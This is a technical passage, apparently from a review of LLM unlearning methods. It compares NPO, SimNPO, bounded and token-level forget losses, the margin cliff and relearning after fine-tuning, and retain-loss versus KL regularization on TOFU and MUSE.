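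In the first experiment, sequences of the second forget type had 5 symbols and all others had 20. NPO damaged performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did in reaching the retrained model's score of 0.44 on the short ones. The settings make this a fairly clean test of the effect of sequence length. Fan and colleagues used $\beta=0.2$ for NPO and 4 for SimNPO, and since 0.2 × 20 = 4, the two methods damp their updates equally on the long sequences. However, NPO's first updates take four times as many terms from a long sequence as from a short one, while SimNPO averages over length, which removes this extra weight on long sequences.

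In the second experiment, all sequences had 20 symbols, but the original model had never been trained on the second forget type. At the same level of damage to retained sequences, NPO left a larger gap between the two types than SimNPO did, which agrees with the split-memorization test on TOFU. This comparison is less clean because the two methods differed in the sharpness of the brake as well as in the reference. The search for the best $\beta$ gave 1 for NPO and 4 for SimNPO. SimNPO divides by sequence length, so its $\beta$ would have to be 20 to match NPO's, and NPO's brake was therefore five times as sharp per symbol.

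Another ablation on Forget05 takes $\beta$ to zero. NPO with a retain loss then becomes GradDiff, and SimNPO becomes a GradDiff in which each forget answer has a weight of $1/|y|$. The length-weighted version had much better forget quality than the ordinary one. Neither version contains a reference model, so at least part of SimNPO's advantage must come from something other than removing the reference. Length averaging is the obvious candidate, but dividing the forget term by $|y|$ also makes the retain term relatively stronger. Fan and colleagues' ablations do not include a length-averaged NPO that keeps the original model as its reference, which would directly separate the effect of length averaging from that of removing the reference.

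### Unequal tuning

Fan and colleagues report better scores for SimNPO than for NPO on TOFU, including a forget quality of 0.99 against 0.79 on Forget05, but they did not tune the two methods in the same way. These are their search ranges for TOFU:

| Setting | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, Forget05 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| $\beta$, Forget10 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Retain weight $\lambda$ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
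| Margin $\gamma$ | none | 0 to 2 |
| Epochs, Forget05 | up to 20 | 10 |
| Epochs, Forget10 | 10 | 10 |

The difference in $\beta$ is mostly a change of units, as the length calculation shows. The difference in $\lambda$ matters more. SimNPO uses a smaller $\lambda$, but its forget term is also smaller by a factor of $|y|$. For a 40-token answer, the weight on the forget gradient starts at about 1/40, so a $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.25 makes the retain weight 2 to 10 times as large as the forget weight. For NPO, whose forget weight starts at 1, the ratio is 0.5 to 1.5. At this length, every SimNPO run in the search therefore weighted the retain term more heavily relative to the forget term than any NPO run did, which may partly explain SimNPO's higher utility.

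The released settings do not establish how large the imbalance was. OPTML-Group's *SimNPO-Unlearned Model on Task "TOFU - Forget05"*, a model card from the researchers' group, is for Forget10 despite its title. It gives $\beta=4.5$, $\gamma=0$ and $\lambda=0.125$ and, like the paper, places $\lambda$ in front of the retain loss. But *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which tunes and compares many unlearning methods, describes a weight on the forget term in SimNPO's official code and adjusts it separately from the retain weight. If 0.125 is the weight on the forget term and the retain loss has a weight of 1, the ratio for a 40-token answer is 320 instead of 5.

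The epoch limits on Forget05 could have favoured either method, because twenty epochs gave NPO more checkpoints to choose from but also more time to damage retained knowledge. On MUSE, Fan and colleagues tuned $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for SimNPO but used the benchmark's settings for NPO. Their WMDP comparison is the most even, with the same search ranges for the learning rate and $\beta$, the same $\lambda$ of 5, and 125 steps for each method. There, SimNPO kept an MMLU accuracy of 48 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for NPO, for the same amount of forgetting.

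Later researchers have used such different settings for SimNPO that they have hardly tested the same method. Li, Wang and colleagues searched $\beta$ from 2.0 to 4.5, close to the original range. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) and *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) both set it to 0.1. At that value, an answer whose per-token probability has already fallen to 0.15 keeps 91 per cent of its relative weight, so the method is nearly the same as length-averaged gradient ascent. In the layered-unlearning experiments, the researchers also gave the forget loss eight times the weight of the retain loss. They had first tried a released SimNPO checkpoint but found that it had not forgotten enough of their test data.

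*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also gives direct evidence against the claim that dropping the reference protects utility. It reports that models trained with SimNPO often moved far from the original model and lost a great deal of utility, even with a retain loss. The paper attributes this to the lack of any term that controls the distance from the original model. However, NPO's loss has no ordinary term of this kind either. It rewards distance from the original model on the forget set, does not include retained text, and uses the reference only to determine when the reward levels off. Even so, the measured loss of utility is a reason to doubt that SimNPO's advantage carries over to other settings.

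Fan and colleagues concede that SimNPO, like NPO, forgets by moving away from the original model and so inevitably loses some utility, and that it has no theoretical guarantees yet. Experiments by Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, suggest that the choice between the two methods matters less than whether a retain loss is added. They had OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn claims from scientific papers. Without a retain loss, both methods noticeably reduced OLMo's MMLU score and Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With one, the models largely kept their general ability, although Llama still lost 17 to 22 points on MMLU when it unlearned medical claims through NPO.

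## Other bounded objectives, and the cost of a loss that saturates

To keep unlearning from going too far, NPO and SimNPO bound the forget loss and scale each response's update by a single weight. Other methods with the same aim limit how uncertain the model has to become, the direction of the update, the size of the weight changes, or how strongly the loss acts on individual tokens. But a loss that saturates early can stop unlearning too soon, so that the model no longer gives an answer but can easily relearn it.

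### Limits on uncertainty, direction and weights

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, define forgetting by entropy instead of likelihood. The entropy of a next-token distribution, $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, is zero when the model is certain of one token. It reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Their **clamped entropy** loss for a forget text of $N$ tokens is

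$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clamp}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

The loss lies between 0 and $\tau\log V$. With the paper's setting of $\tau=0.7$ and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target is 7.26 nats, the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 1,400 tokens. Once a position reaches the target, its gradient is exactly zero, whereas NPO's gradient shrinks without reaching zero. This loss can therefore reach its minimum at finite parameter values, and from then on only the retain term changes the parameters.

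Entropy is bounded even without the clamp, so the clamp's role is to add a stopping point. In a single-seed test on MUSE Books, a composite of forgetting and retention scores was 0.823 with the clamp and 0.780 without it. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put other forget losses into the same framework, the composite fell to 0.160 for gradient ascent, which destroyed the retained knowledge, and to 0.009 for NPO, which left word-for-word memory of the books almost intact. NPO's failure fits the length effect described earlier, since the passages run to 2,048 tokens.

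Other parts of the framework matter more than the clamp. Removing the adaptive constraint on the retain loss lowered the composite score to 0.233, and training all the parameters instead of small added matrices lowered it to 0.459. The composite score rewards over-forgetting, since the retrained model gets only 0.739.

The memorized token does not appear in the clamped loss, so a model could have a loss of zero while giving that token a probability of 36 per cent and spreading the rest evenly over the vocabulary. Greedy decoding would then still output the memorized token. This did not happen in the TOFU runs. On the 10 per cent split, the average probability of the forget answers in a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 0.009, far below the retrained model's 0.116. The high entropy target probably explains why it fell so far below, because a model that has never read about an author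 can still predict most of the words in an English sentence about her. On some forget prompts, the unlearned model outputs strings that aren't language.

**Label-smoothed gradient ascent** changes the direction of the update. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget text with $K-1$ harmless texts, which are similar in content where possible. With $L_f$ for the prediction loss on the forget text and $L_k$ for the loss on the $k$-th harmless text, their label weights give the objective

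$$-\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\Big)L_f\;-\;\frac rK\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}L_k$$

Setting the smoothing rate $r$ to 0 gives plain gradient ascent. With a negative $r$, the model learns the harmless texts and unlearns the forget text more strongly. For example, $K=4$ and $r=-4$ put a weight of 4 on the forget text and 1 on each harmless text. With a small positive $r$, the model unlearns the harmless texts as well. The paper's equations for the update are inconsistent about the sign of $r$, but the label weights match its finding that negative rates worked best on two of three models.

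For TOFU, the harmless texts are the retained examples closest to each forget example, so with a negative rate the method resembles GradDiff with those examples as its retain data. It does not bound the loss, because $-L_f$ can still fall without limit. On the 1 per cent split, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, but only matched plain ascent's 0.0068 for Llama-2-7B. With 40 questions, the rise for OPT-2.7B means that the largest gap between the two distributions shrank from 0.30 to 0.20, or by four questions. Pang and colleagues also tried nine nonzero rates, so the method had nine chances to beat plain ascent.

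Garg and colleagues bound the weight changes instead of the loss. The matrices they add to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ form a low-rank product $AB^\top$, and their **bounded adapter** passes every entry of that product through a bounded function:

$$W=W_0+\phi(AB^\top),\qquad \phi(u)=\tanh(u)\ \text{ or }\ \sin(\omega u)$$

No entry of the addition can exceed 1 in size, however long the ascent runs. They apply $\phi$ only to the addition because applying it to $W_0$ would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. On TOFU, they report high forget quality across different adapter ranks, orders of magnitude above other low-rank methods, though a gap that size is less dramatic than it sounds because forget quality is a p-value. The bound is also too loose to guarantee a working model. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with full fine-tuning, gradient ascent broke the model when no parameter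 had moved by much more than 0.0007.

### Limits on individual tokens

NPO gives every token in a response the same weight, so it suppresses "worked as a" along with "mechanic". Token-level methods give each token its own weight. Wang and colleagues, who made the measurements of NPO's weights above, proposed two. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by $p_t^{\alpha}$, where $p_t$ is the token's current probability. Token-level NPO uses the weight $2p_t^\beta/(p_t^\beta+r_t^\beta)$, where $r_t$ is the token's probability under the original model. A third method, SatImp (for "saturation" and "importance"), uses $p_t^{\beta_1}(1-p_t)^{\beta_2}$, where the second factor reduces the weight of tokens the model is nearly certain of.

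The push on the target token's logit is this weight times $1-p_t$. The table sets every exponent to 1 and $r_t$ to 0.99:

| Token probability | Gradient ascent | Weighted ascent | Token-level NPO | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With $\alpha=1$, weighted ascent lowers the token's probability itself instead of its logarithm, which removes the growing push that makes gradient ascent diverge.

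Giving each token its own weight also avoids a side effect of NPO. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) points out that once NPO has strongly suppressed one content word, the gradient for the whole response collapses. In the answer about Takashi Nakamura's parents, a large enough drop in the probability of "mechanic" would therefore largely stop NPO from suppressing "florist", whereas token-level NPO would continue to suppress it. But a token's probability doesn't show whether it carries a fact. In a memorized answer, "mechanic" and "worked as a" both start near 0.99, so each of these methods gives them about the same weight at first.

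### Where unlearning stops

The same fading that protects the model also removes the pressure to forget. To measure where different methods stop, Yin and colleagues use the **answer margin**, which compares the probability of the correct token $y_t$, written $p_t$, with that of its strongest competitor, written $c_t$:

$$m_\theta(t)=\log\frac{p_t}{c_t}$$

The margin is positive if the correct token ranks first. In the four-token example, "historical" starts at a probability of 0.90 and "romance" at 0.06, so the margin is 2.7. After five steps of gradient ascent, they are at 0.21 and 0.64, and the margin is −1.1. Unlike the loss on the correct token, the margin distinguishes an unsure model from one that is confident in a wrong answer.

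An average over all tokens would mostly reflect easy words, so Yin and colleagues take the margin only at the position in each answer where the model's entropy is highest, then average over the forget set. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, the retrained one-billion-parameter Llama model has a margin of −4.0, which makes the correct token typically about 55 times less likely than its strongest competitor. Applying each of 14 unlearning methods instead of retraining left the model with a margin between −2.3 and −0.1, which makes the correct token roughly 10 to 1.2 times less likely than that competitor.

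The researchers repeated this with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the margin stayed above the retrained model's, a pattern they called the **margin cliff**. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where general utility had collapsed.

By this measure, almost every method under-forgets. However, the position of highest entropy can differ between models, so the comparison may involve different words. The pattern also largely disappears on MUSE News, where 11 of 13 methods have margins within about 1.1 of the retrained model's −6.3.

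Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to the retain term. Retained and forgotten answers share wording, and on TOFU's 10 per cent split about 44 per cent of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. So lowering a token's probability in a forget answer can raise the retain loss, which then pushes the probability back up. If the forget loss saturates, its gradient shrinks as the token becomes unlikely, while the retain term keeps pushing the probability up. Training settles where the two balance, which may be well short of the retrained model.

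Their theorem turns this into an inequality. If the correct token has probability $p$, no competitor can have more than $1-p$, so

$$m\;\geq\;\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the token's log-odds. If the retain term keeps the average log-odds above some floor wherever training settles, and that floor is higher than the retrained model's margin, then the unlearned model's margin must also be higher than the retrained model's.

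The researchers assume the floor and do not derive it, though it is plausible for saturating losses because their gradient shrinks as they saturate. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured log-odds were above the retrained model's margin, so the conclusion follows there without assuming a floor. Because the researchers had already measured the margins, this check adds little to the count of 41. It also doesn't show that the retain term caused the pattern.

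Saturation can't be the whole explanation either, because only ten of the 14 methods have a saturating loss. The other four are:

- GradDiff.
- RMU, which disturbs internal activations.
- PDU, which enforces the retain loss as a constraint.
- UNDIAL, which trains the model towards its own earlier predictions with the memorized token's logit lowered.

For these four, the theorem relies on assuming the floor outright. They still stopped above the retrained model's margin in 11 of 12 combinations.

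### Recovery after further fine-tuning

A barely suppressed answer may be easy to restore. Yin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and then tested it on the rest. For the one-billion-parameter model, the ROUGE-L score on the rest averaged 0.41 across the 14 methods. When asked for the name of an author born in Taipei who writes about leadership, the model unlearned with GradDiff answered "Chen Wei". After the extra fine-tuning, which did not include that question, it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

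The average of 0.41 is close to the ROUGE score of 0.38 that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report on the same split for a retrained model of the same size with no further fine-tuning. Much of the recovered score could therefore come from ordinary answer phrasing. Giving the retrained model the same extra fine-tuning would show how much of the score reflects knowledge that unlearning did not remove.

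Models with a higher margin relative to the retrained model tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the smallest model and 0.78 for the largest. These correlations pool the 14 methods with versions treated to lower the margin, so they partly reflect the difference between treated and untreated models. Whether the loss saturates is a poor guide to recovery. Plain NPO, which has a saturating loss, recovered to 0.35, less than GradDiff at 0.43 or RMU at 0.47.

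Clamped entropy has the same weakness. BLADE's composite score on TOFU fell by 69 per cent on average after further fine-tuning on the forget set. This test scores the model on the same answers it was just trained on, so even a retrained model would do worse afterwards, and the fall overstates how much knowledge had survived. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that their optimizer removes just enough to hide the forgotten text and leaves no safety margin.

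### Margin Calibration

To move models past the cliff, Yin and colleagues propose **Margin Calibration**, a short extra round of training for a model that has already gone through unlearning. It keeps the original method's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{native}}$, and adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{native}}+\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1\kappa\log\big(1+e^{\kappa(m_\theta(t)-m_{\text{ref}}(t))}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_a}\big[\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

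Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $m_{\text{ref}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ come from the retrained model, and $D_a$ is Alpaca, a collection of general instructions unrelated to the forget and retain sets. The middle term is a smooth hinge that penalizes margins above the retrained model's. With $\kappa=5$, its derivative with respect to the margin is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the retrained model's, 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.007 when it is 1 below.

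Yin and colleagues call the hinge non-saturating because its strength depends on the margin instead of the token's probability. It still pushes strongly on a token with probability 0.001 if the margin is too high. But the hinge does weaken once the margin falls below its target, and it has the same form, $\log(1+e^u)$, as NPO's loss. The two differ mainly in their reference point. NPO compares whole-response likelihoods with the original model's, while the hinge compares each token's margin with the retrained model's.

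A second version, for when no retrained model is available, takes its target margins from the original model and replaces the KL term with a hinge on retained text. With those targets, the forget hinge is largely inactive, and most of the forgetting comes from the native loss. Average recovery was still only 0.20, close to the main version's 0.18, but utility was lower (0.07 compared with 0.11).

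The KL term limits damage to the model's general behaviour. The researchers computed it on unrelated instructions because a hinge on retained answers would counteract the forget hinge on names and words that occur in both sets. In a test on five of the methods, adding the KL term to the forget hinge raised utility from 0.09 to 0.15.

For the smallest model, Margin Calibration reduced recovery for every method, lowering the average from 0.41 to 0.18. It also lowered average TOFU utility from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same software evaluated both sets of models. The paper's main table suggests a larger fall, from 0.44, because its before and after scores come from different evaluators. Some methods also lost accuracy on MMLU. On the smallest model, RMU fell from 47 to 27 per cent, which is close to chance. On the largest model, most methods stayed within 3 points of their earlier MMLU scores, but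 JensUn, another saturating method, fell from 67 to 24 per cent.

Part of the gain in robustness may come from over-forgetting. The average margin ended about 31 nats below the retrained model's, far past the point where the hinge's gradient becomes zero. The native loss remains active beyond that point and probably contributes to the over-forgetting. In a membership test based on the model's loss, the average AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.17. An attacker can reverse the test's predictions to get an AUC of 0.83, so the forget set remains easy to identify.

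Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce this drawback by changing how the hinge weights tokens. Giving more weight to positions where the current model has high entropy lowered NPO's recovery from 0.25 to 0.11, but utility fell from 0.21 to 0.03. Spreading the weight evenly over the eight positions where the retrained model is most uncertain worsened both scores for NPO.

Multiplying each token's hinge by $1-p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ worked better because it reduces the penalty on tokens that the retrained model can already predict. Utility rose by 0.03 to 0.08 for NPO, UNDIAL and one NPO variant, while recovery increased by at most 0.036. The same change made the results worse for GradDiff and SimNPO, whose own losses were still driving updates at that stage.

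## Protecting retained knowledge: retain loss or KL to the original model

Bounding the forget loss limits how much each forget example changes the shared parameters, but it does not repair retained facts that those changes damage. Most unlearning runs therefore add a second term, computed on text that the model should handle as before. This term is usually either a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on that text, or a KL regularizer, which penalizes departures from the original model's output distribution.

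### What each term holds fixed

Zhang and colleagues write the two terms as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad
\mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The retain loss uses only the recorded response $y$. The dots in the KL term stand for every possible response, though implementations usually compare the two models' next-token distributions at each position and average the results.

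The retain loss trains the model to predict the retained text. It keeps falling until every token in that text has probability 1, so the model can end up fitting the text better than the original model did. The KL term instead trains the model to match the original model's predictions. It reaches its minimum of zero when every token has the same probability as before unlearning, and any change from there raises it, even one that corrects a mistake.

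Suppose a retained question asks for an author's genre and the recorded answer is "romance", but the original model favours "crime". A few forget updates have since shifted the probabilities. With the original model placed first in the KL divergence, the derivative with respect to each logit is $p_k-p_{\text{ref},k}$, while the retain loss has the familiar $p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$. Gradient descent moves the logits the opposite way:

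| | "crime" | "romance" | "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Current model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Push from the retain loss | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Push from the KL term | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The forget updates happened to improve this answer. The retain loss carries the improvement further, and the KL term undoes it.

The two terms also differ at the first forget update. The KL term has no effect on that update because its gradient is exactly zero while the model is still identical to the original, whereas the retain loss would immediately push "romance" up by 0.7. This difference nearly disappears on memorized text. If the original model gives a recorded token a probability of 0.99, the retain loss pushes it by $1-p$ and the KL term by $0.99-p$. The choice of term therefore matters most for text that the original model predicts poorly.

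### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. KL(original ‖ current) weights each token's log-ratio by its original probability, so the penalty becomes very large if unlearning pushes the probability of a previously likely token close to zero. KL(current ‖ original), used in the formula above, mainly penalizes tokens whose probability has risen above what the original model gave them.

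The two versions hardly differ while the model is still close to the original. In the genre example, the current-first version gives pushes of +0.20, −0.08 and −0.12. If the damage is severe and the current probabilities are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.299, the original-first version pushes "crime" up by 0.6, but the current-first version pushes it up by only 0.007. The current-first version's derivative contains the token's current probability as a factor, so it is poor at restoring a word whose probability unlearning has driven close to zero.

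Papers that report using "KL" may mean either direction of the divergence. Zhang and colleagues put the current model first in their regularizer but the original model first when they measure drift on the forget set. Yin and colleagues put the reference model first in Margin Calibration's KL term.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) combines each of NPO, SimNPO and DPO with either a KL term or the mean squared difference between the original and unlearned models' log-probabilities. The squared difference penalizes a drop in a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.05, while both versions of KL give the rarer token much less weight.

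### The cost of keeping the original model

The KL term needs the original model's predictions on retained text throughout the run. For a seven-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, a second copy takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. NPO already keeps this copy for its forget loss, so adding a KL term only increases the running time. Gradient ascent does not otherwise need the copy, and neither does SimNPO, which removed the original model from NPO's loss. A developer who trains only small added matrices can avoid the second copy, because switching the matrices off recovers the original model.

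Lee and colleagues timed a single update on 32 passages of 2,048 tokens each, using eight A40 graphics cards. Gradient ascent took 4.1 seconds alone, 6.1 with the retain loss and 7.6 with the KL term. NPO took 5.7, 7.6 and 9.1 seconds, in the same order. Each pass through the frozen original model therefore adds about 1.5 seconds, whether it processes the forget text for NPO or the retained text for the KL term.

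Computing the original model's outputs in advance works well for NPO, which needs only one number per response. But the KL term needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these for 1.6 million tokens of text, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and two bytes per number, takes about 100 gigabytes.

### Why neither term bounds gradient ascent

Both terms depend only on the model's predictions on retained text. If a change to the parameters makes the forget set ever less likely without affecting those predictions, the ascent loss falls without limit and neither term changes. The current-first KL penalty is even weaker, because at any one position it can't exceed $-\log$ of the original model's smallest token probability. That limit is 2.3 in the genre example, while the ascent loss has no lower bound.

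Text that the two sets share is better protected, but only if the retain weight $\lambda$ is large enough. Take a word that occurs in the same context in a forget answer and a retained one, and consider only its own logit. Gradient ascent pushes it down by $1-p$ and the retain loss pushes it up by $\lambda(1-p)$, for a net push of

$$(\lambda-1)(1-p)$$

The word's probability $p$ falls towards 0 if the retain weight $\lambda$ is below 1 and rises towards 1 if $\lambda$ is above 1. It doesn't settle in between because the forget and retain gradients depend on $p$ in the same way. A KL term with the original model as its first argument can create an equilibrium at $p=(\lambda p_{\text{ref}}-1)/(\lambda-1)$, but only if $\lambda p_{\text{ref}}$ is greater than 1.

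Under NPO, the adaptive weight $W$ scales the downward push on a word's probability, which balances the retain loss's upward push when $W=\lambda$. A retain loss of any positive weight therefore stops the fall. For a one-word answer with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the word's probability settles at a third of its original value.

Garg and colleagues concluded from the growing weights in their GradDiff runs that the ascent term is the problem, and experiments on TOFU support this. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) tested GradDiff on Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B and found a significant loss of utility, which it attributes to gradient ascent. Replacing the ascent loss with the bounded inverted hinge loss largely preserved utility.

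### Raising the retain weight on Forget10

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of NPO's retain loss from 0 to 5 on TOFU's 10 per cent split, keeping everything else the same. Model utility rose throughout, as one would expect. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5.

They conjecture that the retain loss helps the model keep its answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the specific facts. The model's answers would then have the right form but the wrong names, much like those of the retrained model. This fits how TOFU computes forget quality, since the truth ratio compares answers written to the same template. A model that has lost the template assigns all of them low probability.

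A simpler explanation also fits the sweep. NPO without a retain loss may overshoot the retrained model, in which case anything that slows unlearning would raise forget quality, whether or not the retain and forget sets share templates. Forget quality can't distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't show whether a model has unlearned too little or too much. A retain set with different sentence patterns would be a better test, since it should help much less if the conjecture is right.

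Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decline above a retain weight of 2 occurred because the NPO term had become too small. Under AdamW, raising the retain weight in effect lowers the forget weight. NPO makes up a third of the total weight when the retain weight is 2, but only a sixth when it is 5. Because the number of epochs was fixed, some of the decline may be due to unfinished unlearning.

The best retain weight also depends on the size of the forget set. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, the best weight was below 5, but Zhang and colleagues used 5 to forget 50 per cent of the dataset and 12 to forget 90 per cent.

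Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, argue against any fixed weight because early updates should favour forgetting and later ones should restore utility. A constant weight, they say, either lets the model collapse or leaves forgetting incomplete. This problem is worst for examples whose forget and retain gradients are strongly entangled.

Their method alternates between the two goals. It first takes a few ascent steps, typically five or ten, on an objective $\Phi$, which is the forget set's prediction loss minus a penalty on the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients. It then takes one step to lower

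$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri intend the squared-gradient penalty to keep the model at a maximum of $\Phi$, but the prediction loss has no finite maximum. For a single token, the gradient of this loss is smallest when the model has memorized that token. The penalty alone would therefore favour memorization, and the method relies on the ascent steps to prevent that.

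### Moderate KL on the forget set

KL divergence from the original model can also be measured on the forget set, where unlearning is meant to change the model's outputs to some extent. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier method by Chen and Yang that maximizes this divergence. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU runs, it grew explosively under gradient ascent and GradDiff, but under NPO it rose slowly and levelled off at a moderate value. In their synthetic task, methods that ended with a very large or very small divergence did worse than those that ended in between.

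A moderate value makes sense because the retrained model is only a finite distance from the original. Suppose a single token has the average probabilities from Forget05, 0.99 under the original model and 0.15 under the retrained one, and all other tokens are grouped together. The retrained model's divergence from the original is then 1.8 nats. A model that gives the token a probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.6 nats. Maximizing the divergence would favor this second model, even though the retrained model is the target.

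But the output can be unreadable even when the divergence is moderate. KL(original ‖ unlearned) weights each token by its probability under the original model, so nearly all the weight falls on the memorized token. The divergence is therefore almost the same whether the lost probability moves to a plausible alternative or spreads over thousands of random tokens. Choosing the right divergence at which to stop would also require the retrained model, so the divergence is more useful as a warning sign than as a stopping rule.

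### The two terms on MUSE and TOFU

Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO with each term on both MUSE corpora. Without a retain term, both methods scored zero on retained questions. With one, the scores were:

| Corpus and method | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | KnowMem, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News, retrained** | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Ascent + retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
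| Ascent + KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO + KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
| **Books, retrained** | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −26.5 |
| Ascent + KL | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | −30.8 |
| NPO + KL | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |

The KL term preserved more retained knowledge than the retain loss in all four pairs, by 5 to 27 points. The retain loss removed more word-for-word memory in all four, but it pushed memorization well below the retrained model's level, and the KL runs ended closer to that level. On forget-set questions, the retain loss gave the lower score in every pair except NPO on News, while the KL term's score was closer to the retrained model's in every pair except gradient ascent on News.

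Neither the retain loss nor the KL term brought PrivLeak within the accepted 5 per cent. On News, the runs with the retain loss over-unlearned almost as far as the measure allows, while those with the KL term left the forget articles nearly as recognizable as before unlearning, when PrivLeak was −99.8. On Books, PrivLeak was closer to zero with the retain loss.

Part of the KL term's advantage on News comes from changing the model less. Ascent with KL kept 79 per cent of the original model's score on forget-set questions and 81 per cent on retained ones, while ascent with the retain loss kept 49 per cent of each. NPO with the retain loss kept more of the forget-set score (85 per cent) than of the retained score (73 per cent), the reverse of what unlearning is meant to do. The KL term was more selective on Books, where NPO with KL kept 42 per cent of the forget-set score and 67 per cent of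 the retained score.

The runs also differed in length. Lee and colleagues' rule was to stop at the first epoch where the model's score on retained knowledge fell below the retrained model's, or at the tenth epoch if it never did. On Books, they list one epoch for both runs with the retain loss, but five for ascent with KL and four for NPO with KL. If these figures are right, the KL term preserved more knowledge over a longer run, which strengthens the case for it. But the figures don't fit the rule well, because the original model scores 66.9 on retained Books questions, already below the retrained model's 74.5. Every run should therefore have stopped after one epoch unless its score first rose by nearly 8 points.

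On TOFU, gradient ascent performed poorly with either a retain loss or a KL term. Maini and colleagues concluded that none of the baselines they tested unlearned effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, which weighted the forgetting and retention terms equally, ascent with a KL term failed on Forget05 and Forget10, as did GradDiff. On Forget10, only NPO with the retain loss reached a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

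The retain loss may look better on TOFU than on MUSE because in TOFU, unlike in MUSE, it trains on the material that the utility score covers, so it can directly restore the tested answers. Wang and colleagues make TOFU more like MUSE by using 400 retained question-answer pairs only for evaluation, not during unlearning. They reason that a developer usually can't train on everything the model should keep.

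### Which text to retain

A retain term protects the knowledge its examples share with the forget set or with the model's other uses, so the choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of loss. *Opt-Out* (2024), which removes knowledge about particular people or things, argues that general text such as Wikitext may fail to separate the target from related information. It instead collects retain data on ten close neighbours of each target, chosen from people whose frequently viewed Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it.

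The benefit of using near neighbours as retain data can be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced its neighbour set with general Wiki data, the score for knowledge of the neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with the retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the KL term. Switching from the retain loss to the KL term made a bigger difference than changing the data, but the average score on the forget set was also about 0.05 higher with the KL term, so some of the KL term's advantage may come from weaker unlearning.

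*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that a more diverse mix of neighbours balanced forgetting and utility better than any single neighbour set. It also found that the usual practice of pairing each forget example with one retain example was inefficient, and that cycling through the data gave more stable results.

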